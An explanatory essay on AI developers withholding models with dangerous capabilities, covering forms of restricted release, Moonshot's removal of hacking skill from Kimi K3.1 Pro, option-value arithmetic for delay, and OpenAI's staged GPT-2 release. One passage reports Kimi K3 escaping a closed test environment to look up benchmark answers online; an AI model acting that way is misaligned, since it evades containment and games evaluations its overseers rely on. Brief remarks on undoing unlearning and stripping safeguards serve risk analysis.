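# Withholding AI Models with Dangerous Capabilities: The Argument from Uncertainty and Its Limits

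## What withholding a model means and what the charge of alarmism says

AI developers sometimes withhold a finished model from general release because they cannot rule out that somebody would do serious harm with it. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help, only to selected firms under a programme named Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines that programme. Defenders of such decisions call them ordinary risk management under uncertainty, while critics call them alarmism, marketing or a cover for secrecy.

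Part of the dispute comes from imprecise terms. Withholding is a developer's decision not to make a finished model, or its full capabilities, generally available, either temporarily or permanently. This covers anything from locking a model away to publishing a slightly weaker version of it. "Alarmism" is even less precise, and people often use it for quite different complaints.

### The forms of withholding

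A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and train it further. A developer can release the file, or keep it and let people send requests to a copy on the developer's own servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a theory of safe deployment on this difference. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the model without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. This requires use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which keep users from retraining or copying the model to get around the use controls.

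Attempts to restrict a model while still publishing its file tend to fail. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a working chatbot.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted systems developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. A fully open release includes training data and code as well as weights. More open access lets outsiders study and audit more of a system but leaves the developer with less control over it.

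The closed end is no release at all. The public may still know that the system exists, as with Google's image generator Imagen, but in the most extreme case only a few people inside the company know. More recently, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, which the Science Media Centre covered in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. A delay withholds the model until a set date or until a condition is met.

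In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps and reviews the results between them, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. A leak can disrupt this plan. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted launch. Restricted access, which Solaiman calls gating, limits a model to selected users, and a developer can combine it with hosting or with downloads. It works much better with hosting, because a vetted user who has the weights can pass them on.

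The mildest form of withholding is to offer hosted access to a model without releasing its weights, which is so common that many people would not call it withholding. Developers do this for mixed reasons. Shevlane notes, for example, that OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, private partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation.

A developer can also release a model with safeguards such as refusals, filters and account monitoring. Several companies did this in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

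None of these labels shows who can use a model. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which also depends on having the resources and skill to use it. For example, a downloadable model with trillions of parameters is of little use to someone with only a laptop.

### Removing a capability: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The remaining form of withholding is to remove a capability before release. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of nearly 3 trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company offered the model immediately through its apps and API, and the full weights were to follow by 4 November.

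During development, Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rise steadily. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, though the security tasks make this slightly harder to accept. Moonshot removed the security material and tasks but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything, using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing.

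The version with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so the removal took back about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so the removal put the released version below a model it would otherwise have beaten. The measure therefore achieved its stated aim, at least among open models, though it would look weak if the aim had been a harmless model.

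Anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the removed ability back in, and how hard that is depends heavily on how it was removed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, note that users can rapidly undo "unlearning" applied to a finished model, while filtering the original training data holds up better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models that had never seen text on dual-use biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining. Glarou and Jaggi went further and actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. Their small model then needed over 20 times as much retraining text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. But these results concern biology and medicine. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept, so K3.1 Pro may well be easier to retrain.

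Developers can also combine removal with restricted access. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that concentrates sensitive knowledge in a small part of the network during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users.

### What a developer can take back

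| Form | What outsiders get | Can the developer tighten it later? |
|---|---|---|
| No release, or delay | Nothing for now | Nothing to tighten |
| Staged release | Weaker versions first, or a few users first | Yes for hosted stages, no for published weights |
| Restricted access | The model, for vetted users | Yes, if the weights stay with the developer |
| Hosted access | The model, through the developer's servers | Yes |
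| Release with safeguards | The model behind filters and refusals | Yes if hosted; users can strip safeguards from open weights |
| Removal of a capability | A model that lacks the ability or has less of it | No, once the weights are public |

A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, though it cannot recover the benefits that people missed in the meantime. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that after launch a host can still monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. A developer that releases the weights instead loses all of these options with the first download. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, anyone determined can get the file from someone who saved it. Ending hosted access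 prevents future use but does nothing about an exploit that a user has already obtained.

### Danger, and three ways of not knowing

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute substantially to serious harm, through misuse or through the model's own actions. Developers mainly test whether a model can help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Toh and Jain add persuasion and a model's ability to copy itself. Most of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protection and attack. The ability to find software flaws, for example, is useful both to attackers and to programmers who want to fix them. Moonshot defended its open release partly by arguing that small teams could check old code that nobody reviews. Shevlane describes a further level of dual use, in which people can modify even a system built only for good purposes to serve bad ones.

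People judging how likely the harm is can be in one of three states of knowledge. Under risk, they know the probabilities, as an insurer does with house fires. Under uncertainty, they can name the possible outcomes, but the probabilities are unknown or disputed. Under ignorance, there are possible outcomes that nobody has thought of. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921.

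Suppose a release might cause $10 billion of harm, and waiting six months would prevent all of it at a cost of $100 million. Waiting is worth the cost if the chance of harm is above 1%. A developer who knows the chance is 3% can decide from this calculation alone. But if one competent expert puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 5%, the first estimate favors release and the second favors waiting, so the developer needs some further rule for choosing. If the worst outcome is one that nobody has listed, the $10 billion figure is also wrong.

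Decisions about new models are mostly made under uncertainty, and in some cases under ignorance. A host with years of logs may know the rate of payment fraud on its accounts, but nobody has a comparable record for novices attempting biological weapons with a model released last month. An example of ignorance comes from Constantin, who reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a closed test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online, which is not the sort of outcome a list of misuse risks would have contained.

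### Three accusations in one word

In its plain sense, alarmism means raising more alarm than the evidence available at the time supports. *Democratic Alarmism*, a political-theory paper about leaders who frighten the public, ties the word more closely to deception. Leaders inflate a threat when they present it as graver or nearer than they believe it to be, or as likelier than the available information indicates. An honest overestimate of how grave a danger is would be alarmism in the plain sense but not deception. Critics of AI developers move between the two meanings, and often add a complaint about the developer's actions rather than its beliefs. It helps to separate three charges: exaggeration, disproportion and insincerity.

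To prove exaggeration, a critic needs evidence of what the tests on the model found, how good those tests were, and what the developer could have known at the time. Later events are a poor guide. *Democratic Alarmism* cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens for the observation that a warning which succeeds in reducing a danger will look like scaremongering afterwards. A year without incident after a developer withholds a model is therefore equally consistent with a false alarm and a successful precaution. An accurate warning can also exaggerate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the same paper discusses, found that people who hear of a shocking worst case greatly overestimate its likelihood relative to milder outcomes. A developer that says "We cannot rule out a catastrophe" may therefore mislead people if it gives no idea how likely the milder outcomes are.

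A critic can accept everything the developer believes about the danger and still call withholding the model disproportionate. Whether the critic is right depends on who lost the use of the model and for how long, whether a milder form of withholding would have worked as well, and whether attackers could get the same ability elsewhere. The model's test scores are not enough to settle this on their own.

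A charge of insincerity concerns whether the people giving a warning believe it. Evidence for the charge would be internal messages, or conduct that makes no sense if the stated fear is real, such as careless handling of the supposedly dangerous weights. Profit from a warning is a reason to look for such evidence, but does not prove insincerity. Even proof of insincerity would not establish the motive, because *Democratic Alarmism* distinguishes malign alarmism, which serves the speaker's own power, from benign alarmism, which overstates a threat in a sincere attempt to avert it.

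A company that withholds a model can exaggerate the danger, respond disproportionately, or be insincere, and it can do any one of these without the others. A company that honestly misreads a test and holds a model back for two weeks, with almost no harm done, has only exaggerated. Another might sincerely and correctly believe that its model writes working exploits, but respond disproportionately by keeping it from hospitals and small software firms while an equally able model is free to download. A third might be insincere, issuing a warning purely for publicity that its own executives think is nonsense, even if the warning happens to be correct.

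### The argument in five premises

Put as strongly as it can be, the case for withholding a particular model runs:

1. Serious harm from the model is possible, and nobody can rule it out.
2. Release is hard to undo.
3. Waiting yields information about the danger or protection against it.
4. Waiting costs less than the harm it may avert.
5. Withholding in fact changes who has the capability.

Therefore the developer should withhold the model for as long as all five hold.

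A critic who alleges exaggeration disputes premise 1, and one who alleges disproportion disputes the claims about drawbacks and effects in premises 3 to 5. Showing that the developer is insincere would refute none of these premises, since a liar can make a sound argument. Insincerity still matters in practice because the developer usually holds most of the evidence for premise 1, and outsiders have to decide how far to trust its word.

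Premise 1 is weak because it is too easy to satisfy. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites this alongside Anthropic's admission the same month that, after extensive testing, the company could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 was publicly available anyway. If no test can rule out harm, then "we cannot rule it out" is true of every capable model, so it cannot by itself identify which ones to withhold. The premise needs some positive evidence of danger, such as a working exploit or a measured increase in what novices can do with the model's help.

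Premise 2 applies fully to open weights but is much weaker for a hosted model, where the developer can still cut off a user. An argument against publishing weights therefore doesn't automatically apply to hosted access. Premise 3 depends on how people use the delay, which achieves nothing unless someone monitors misuse and studies the risks. Solaiman describes the gaps in a staged release as periods for this work, which takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

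The fourth premise has a simple form. Let *p* be the probability of harm after an immediate release, *H* its size, *a* the share of that harm which waiting would avert, and *C* the cost of waiting. Waiting pays when

*p* × *a* × *H* > *C*.

The invented example above set *a* at 1. If waiting averts only a fifth of the harm, the chance of harm has to exceed 5% instead of 1% to justify waiting. If waiting averts none of the harm, no probability is high enough to justify it.

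Premise 5 has the most bearing on the size of *a*, and it is the one that a developer cannot establish by studying its own model. An attacker who can download an equivalent model loses nothing when this one is withheld, while a defender with fewer resources may lose a lot. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore proposes assessing each group separately. Its proposed release memorandum would name the period under consideration, list the kinds of actor affected, estimate each one's chance of getting the capability with and without release, and state what new facts would reopen the decision.

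## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The condition for waiting, *p* × *a* × *H* > *C*, sets no minimum for *p*. If the harm is large enough, a developer can think a disaster very unlikely and still have good reason to hold a model back. A head teacher empties a school over a smell of gas without expecting an explosion, because the harm of a lost lesson is small compared with the harm of an explosion, even multiplied by its low probability.

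The rest of the argument uses an invented example. A model stays useful for two periods of, say, six months each, and yields 3 units of benefit in each period. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a single irreversible harm of 100 units. The most likely result of release, by far, is 6 units of benefit and no harm. But the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so releasing now is worth only 6 − 5 = 1. At a 6% chance of danger, the benefit equals the expected loss. At 7%, release is worth −1, and the developer should withhold the model permanently despite being 93% sure that it is harmless. So a developer can be right to withhold a model even if its own staff think it is probably harmless.

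The same arithmetic can justify withholding any model if we can choose *H* freely. Raising the harm from 100 units to 10,000 lowers the break-even chance from 6% to 0.06%, and no existing test could show that a capable model's risk is below that. Expected-loss reasoning therefore needs some evidence for both *H* and *p*, and it gives no guidance where nobody can defend a figure for *p*.

### The option to decide later

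So far the example has compared releasing now with never releasing, but a developer can usually also wait, find out more and then decide. Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied land that its owner can either preserve or develop. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral, meaning that they judge gambles only by their expected value.

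A planner who keeps a forest can still build a road through it after learning what the forest is worth, but a planner who has already built the road can't use that information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. If the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it yields 320 in total and developing it later yields 140. If it turns out to be worth little, keeping it yields 60 and developing it later still yields 140. A planner who waits to find out can therefore get 320 in the first case and 140 rather than 60 in the second.

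Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the two-period formula. Write 1 for "released" and 0 for "held back", *B*₁ and *B*₂ for the benefits in the two periods, θ for the unknown fact (here, whether the model is dangerous) and E for an expected value. The three plans are then worth:

- Release now: *V*(1) = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)]
- Wait and learn: *V*(0) = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]
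- Wait without learning: *V\**(0) = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}

The last two lines differ only in the order of "E" and "max". A developer who learns θ first can pick the better option in each case, while one who learns nothing has to pick a single option based on the average. The difference between the two values, *V*(0) − *V\**(0), is the quasi-option value. The formula includes no term for risk aversion, and the quasi-option value can never be negative because choosing after learning θ cannot do worse on average than choosing before.

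The example is simplest if we count the harm in the second period, whenever the model was released. *B*₁ is then 3 for a released model and 0 for one held back. *B*₂ is 0 for a model held back, 3 for a safe released model, and 3 − 100 = −97 for a dangerous one.

- Release now: 3 + (0.95 × 3) + (0.05 × −97) = 1
- Wait and learn: 0 + (0.95 × 3) + (0.05 × 0) = 2.85
- Wait without learning: 0 + max{0, −2} = 0

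Waiting is worth 1.85 units more than immediate release, even though immediate release has positive expected value. By waiting, the developer gives up 3 units for certain and avoids a 5% chance of losing 97, which is worth 4.85. The break-even probability solves 6 − 100*p* = 3(1 − *p*), which gives 3/97, or about 3.1%. If the probability is between 3.1% and 6%, releasing immediately is better than never releasing but worse than waiting.

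The value of waiting depends on the developer learning something. If nobody learns anything during the first period, releasing in the second is worth 3 − 5 = −2, because the developer has lost half the benefit and still faces all of the original risk. That is worse than both releasing at the start and never releasing. Fisher likewise argues that postponing an investment gains nothing without learning.

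Releasing now can be the right choice even when the developer would learn something by waiting. Traeger (2013) derives the exact rule in *What's the Option?*, correcting Fisher, who had treated two different measures of option value as the same. An irreversible step is worth taking now only if its value, compared with never taking it, exceeds the quasi-option value plus what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later even without new information. In the example, immediate release is worth 1, the quasi-option value is 2.85 and the simple option value is 0, so the developer should wait. If the chance of danger is lowered to 2%, immediate release is worth 4, the quasi-option value is 1.94 and the simple option value is 1. The developer would still learn something valuable by waiting, but it should release now because 4 is more than 2.94.

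Lowering *p* from 5% to 2% was enough to reverse the answer, so the estimate of danger matters at least as much as the theory of waiting. The OECD chapter describes a study of forest conservation in Costa Rica with a similar result. Quasi-option value justified more conservation, but it mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly.

### When the test is imperfect

After six months, a developer has a test result, which may be wrong. Suppose the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like the one in the example, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe, so the test flags 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. The developer releases the other 865, of which 855 are safe and 10 are dangerous. The average value per model is (855 × 3 − 10 × 97) / 1,000, or about 1.6, so waiting for this test still beats releasing now.

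Of the 135 models that the developer withholds, 95 are harmless, so it is wrong in roughly 70% of these cases even though it follows the better policy. Later proof that one withheld model was harmless is therefore very little evidence about whether the policy was sensible.

If the test catches only 60% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, waiting is worth about 0.6 and the developer should release at once rather than wait. The two options are equally good when the test catches about 68%. Below about 47%, the test is useless because even a model that passed would be too risky to release for the one remaining period.

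| Plan, with a 5% chance of danger | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Wait, learn the truth, release if safe | 2.85 |
| Wait for a test that catches 80% | 1.6 |
| Release now | 1 |
| Wait for a test that catches 60% | 0.6 |
| Never release | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | −2 |

Developers can rarely say which of these rows applies to them. Other industries use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), methods for building safety cases for the most capable AI models are still at an early stage, and there is little guidance on how to use test results in them. It also warns that safety cases are less useful when the risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. A developer that justifies a delay by citing planned tests should at least estimate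 how likely those tests are to catch the danger, since in this example 60% and 80% lead to opposite decisions.

Waiting can also give people time to protect themselves. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) treats this as a second reason to go slowly, because people can write rules for a technology or develop defenses while it stays small. In the example, a developer that learns nothing but gives others six months to prepare gets 3 − 5(1 − *a*), where *a* is again the share of the harm averted. This is better than immediate release if the preparations avert more than 60% of the harm. That threshold is high, and it becomes harder to reach if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime.

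### Benefits that people lose for good

Critics can argue that withholding a model also causes irreversible harm. A patient could die because a useful model came six months late, or criminals could permanently destroy a hospital's records through a flaw that the model would have found. As the OECD chapter notes, climate policy also carries a risk of irreversible loss either way, since money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, but more serious warming would be permanent.

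The objection is sound, but the calculation already includes it, because every plan that involves waiting permanently loses the 3 units of benefit from the first period. Since releasing and waiting can both cause irreversible losses, irreversibility alone can't decide between them, and the size of the lost benefit matters. In the example, waiting to learn the truth beats release by 1.85, so if the first period's benefit were above 4.85 instead of 3, the developer should release at once. A model that finds flaws criminals are already exploiting could well exceed that threshold.

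A formal model's starting assumptions can bias its answer to this question. The welfare model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* applies a one-time penalty to open weights because nobody can recall them. Restriction can also cause lasting losses, for example through a break-in at the provider or a failure that hits every user of one service at once. The model allows for these losses but sets them to zero in its main scenario, which favors controlled access, and varies them only in further runs.

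A defender of withholding does better to reply that the urgent benefits often go to a fairly small group. If vetted hospitals or software maintainers can use the model during the wait, their benefit adds to the value of waiting. In the example, one unit of such benefit, at little extra risk, would raise that value from 2.85 to almost 3.85. Early access does nothing for people outside the group, so how much it helps depends on whom the developer lets in.

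### Access that the developer can cut off

The example assumed that the developer cannot undo a release. For a hosted model this is only partly true. Say the developer monitors the model and, if it proves dangerous, shuts it down during the first period after a share *k* of the harm has happened. Releasing now is then worth

(0.95 × 6) + 0.05 × (3 − 100*k*) = 5.85 − 5*k*.

This is more than 2.85, the value of waiting for perfect information, whenever *k* is below 0.6. A developer that can prevent more than 40% of the harm by cutting off access should therefore offer the hosted model now.

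How much revocability helps depends on the type of harm. A fraud operation that needs the model every day stops when the developer closes its account, so *k* may be small. A user who has obtained an exploit or instructions for a weapon keeps them after losing access, so *k* is close to 1 and the hosted release is nearly as irreversible as a published file. The developer also has to notice the misuse in time. Withdrawing a system becomes harder as customers come to rely on it, and *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gives this as one reason for treating some adoption of AI as irreversible. Revocability is therefore a strong argument for hosted access when the feared harm builds up gradually, but a weak one when a single successful misuse is enough to cause it.

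### Evidence that comes only from use

OpenAI and others defend iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, learns from how people use it and then improves the safety measures (Fortune, 2025). If the important evidence comes only from use, waiting produces none of it. In the example built to support waiting, waiting then yields at most 0 and immediate release yields 1, so the example supports immediate release instead.

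The economist Gans has modelled the general case, in which a regulator decides how widely people may adopt a technology in each of two periods, without knowing whether it is harmful. Under "lab learning", evidence arrives at a fixed rate however many people use the technology. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of users. Suppose a technology yields 1 unit of benefit per period and, if harmful, also does 3 units of harm per period. Over a single period, the regulator should allow it only if the chance of harm is below one third. If the regulator can watch what happens and withdraw the technology, the first period also serves as an experiment, and allowing it is worthwhile up to a one-half chance of harm, ignoring discounting.

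The table shows Gans's results on how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. An optimist here is a regulator who would allow the technology based on the existing evidence.

| Source of evidence | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More adoption | Less for an optimist, more for a pessimist |
| Laboratory | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

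Economists reach opposite conclusions about delay. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) found that society should adopt such technologies gradually. Gans traces the difference to the paper's assumption that knowledge about harm comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Good evidence shows that developers learn things from a model's use that they would otherwise miss. OpenAI opened its API to outside developers in June 2020. About two years later, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that it would have learned far less from research alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case. The company had given some staff a model trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access,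 built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

But the second case also undermines the step from "we learn from use" to "we should release". OpenAI learned about these failures from limited use inside the company, and could stop when it saw them. A developer can look for a similar middle course. In the running example, suppose the developer admits a tenth of the eventual users in the first period. It gains 0.3 units of benefit and risks a tenth of the harm, an expected loss of 0.5. If the trial reveals the danger, the developer stops; otherwise it releases the model fully. If *q* is the probability that the trial reveals a danger that exists, the plan is worth 2.65 − 4.35(1 − *q*), which beats immediate release when *q* is above about 62%.

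How well a small trial can expose a harm depends on the danger. In Gans's model, a trial with a tenth of the users has only a 10% chance of exposing a harm, which would make it pointless here. A model that deletes files without permission, though, may do so as readily for the first hundred users as for the first million. A few hundred vetted testers probably don't include anyone who wants to build a biological weapon. Such a person might not show up early in a general release either, and then the first clear evidence would be the disaster itself. Learning by doing works in Gans's model because the harm recurs every period and the regulator can stop it after seeing it once, but a single harm of 100 is already done by the time the regulator sees it. Near misses may still give some warning, so the argument for deployment keeps some force even here, but it is much weaker than for fraud or spam.

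People also disagree about how much experience with one model helps in making the next one safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to picture the arrival of human-level AI as a sudden jump and now sees it as one point in a continuous development. If that is right, lessons from today's model should mostly apply to the next one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that models may change in important ways from one to the next, so that old precautions stop working or no longer fit the threats. On this view, a company that reacts only to harms it can already observe will react too late, because capabilities are growing exponentially. The objection is strongest when a model has a new ability, because the safe use of earlier models is then poor evidence that the new one is safe.

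Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in one model. A firm learns by scaling a technology up, which it cannot reverse, and by letting time pass, which delays the gains. Some side effects appear only after both enough use and enough time. They propose an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the firm learns. They do not advocate stopping, and they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large models looks premature in hindsight, since continued scaling did no significant harm and taught people a great deal.

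For a single developer, the nearest equivalent is a staged release. But when partial release is possible, the advice to lean towards the reversible choice becomes less reliable. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that some of the original conclusions need changing when a decision-maker can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the effect as more general than economists had thought, but also identifies conditions under which it fails. The most cautious first step is not always the best one, because a small release may produce the information the developer is waiting for.

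### Postponement without end

A developer can always think of another test. If "we'll know more in six months" is a good reason to wait in January, it may seem just as good in July, and a temporary delay can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

The theory does contain a stopping rule. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that a firm should go ahead with an irreversible investment once deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the running example, with two useful periods left and no false alarms, the rule is to wait only if

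*p* × *q* × 97 > 3,

where *q* is now the chance that one more period of waiting exposes a danger that exists. At a 5% chance of danger, *q* has to be above 62%.

A developer that follows the rule will eventually stop waiting. Suppose the model has three useful periods instead of two and passes the 80% test during the first. Its chance of being dangerous falls from 5% to about 1.2%. Another round of the same test would avert an expected loss of about 0.9 but forgo 3 units of benefit, so the developer should release. If the tests instead keep coming back inconclusive, *p* stays the same but *q* is evidently low, so there is again no reason to wait, and the developer has to choose between releasing and never releasing. It should release at 5%, but at 8% it should withhold the model permanently and openly defend the decision as a judgment about expected loss, without promising more tests that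 it doesn't expect to settle anything.

However, nothing makes a developer apply the rule honestly, and the developer may be the only party that can estimate *q*. Setting a deadline in advance is the obvious remedy. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a deadline in a related problem, how fast a company develops stronger models. A regulator promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the regulator has to break one of these promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and Gan stresses that nobody knows its true productivity.

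A fixed release date for a withheld model would carry the same risk, since the date could come before the protection is ready. The developer could avoid this by setting a date for a decision instead. It would commit to publishing, by that date, what it had learned, its new estimate of the danger, and its reasons for releasing the model, holding it for one more specified test, or giving up on release.

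## Judging a decision by what was known at the time: GPT-2

OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for nine months in 2019, then published it, and no disaster followed. The company has since cited the episode as an example of outsized caution, while a former employee who helped plan the release still defends the decision. Enough records survive to distinguish what OpenAI could have known in February 2019 from what people learned later.

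### The announcement

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight language tests without special training for any of them. Given an opening sentence, it could write a page of coherent prose, though users often needed a few tries, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

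OpenAI listed four misuses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It therefore published a technical paper and a model about 8% of the full size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

The company wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today" and called the decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and expected only to limit how many would do so at first and to give people more time to discuss the implications. It promised to return to the subject in six months but set no release date.

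### Nine months of larger releases

In May, OpenAI announced that it would release the model in stages. It published the second-smallest version and gave the two largest to selected research partners. It published the third-smallest in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported what OpenAI and its partners had learned in the meantime.

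| Month of release (2019) | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 | Accuracy of a simple detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported | 88% |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | not reported |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | not reported |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 74% |

The credibility scores in the table come from the second of two studies by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. In the first, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article, and the researchers picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the real article. Hand-picking makes a model's writing look better than it usually is, so Kreps and McCain used an automated process in the second study, which is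 also closer to how a spammer would work. Many readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

Detecting GPT-2's output was harder than the accuracy figures suggest. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But suppose a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 95 of those 100 but also flag 495 posts by humans, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Attackers could also retrain the model to disguise its output. After OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, a simpler detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

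Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be useful to extremists. They retrained it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and each version produced consistent propaganda for its ideology.

OpenAI also looked for people misusing the model. Its staff watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. They found some talk of misuse but no sign that anyone was writing code to carry it out, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted their interest. OpenAI could not learn much from this monitoring about what states or skilled criminal groups were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

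The follow-up work mostly confirmed that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI had feared, but found almost nobody using it that way. In August, OpenAI wrote that the credibility results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It still released the full model in November, partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and the full model's text was only slightly more convincing than that of the version already public. By then, other groups had published larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, so the last months of delay served largely as practice.

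### What people said in 2019

At the end of that year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that many machine-learning researchers saw a deliberate effort to create hype, while people working on AI policy were largely positive, even if they did not think GPT-2 especially risky. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, called the announcement a publicity stunt.

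Other critics focused on the effects of withholding the model. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that doing so would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious people, who could rebuild it from what was already public.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but criticized how it did so. OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and had given reporters but not academics access to the full model. The resulting coverage included a headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. No vendor could fix society's exposure to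 fake text, and OpenAI had set no end date for the secrecy.

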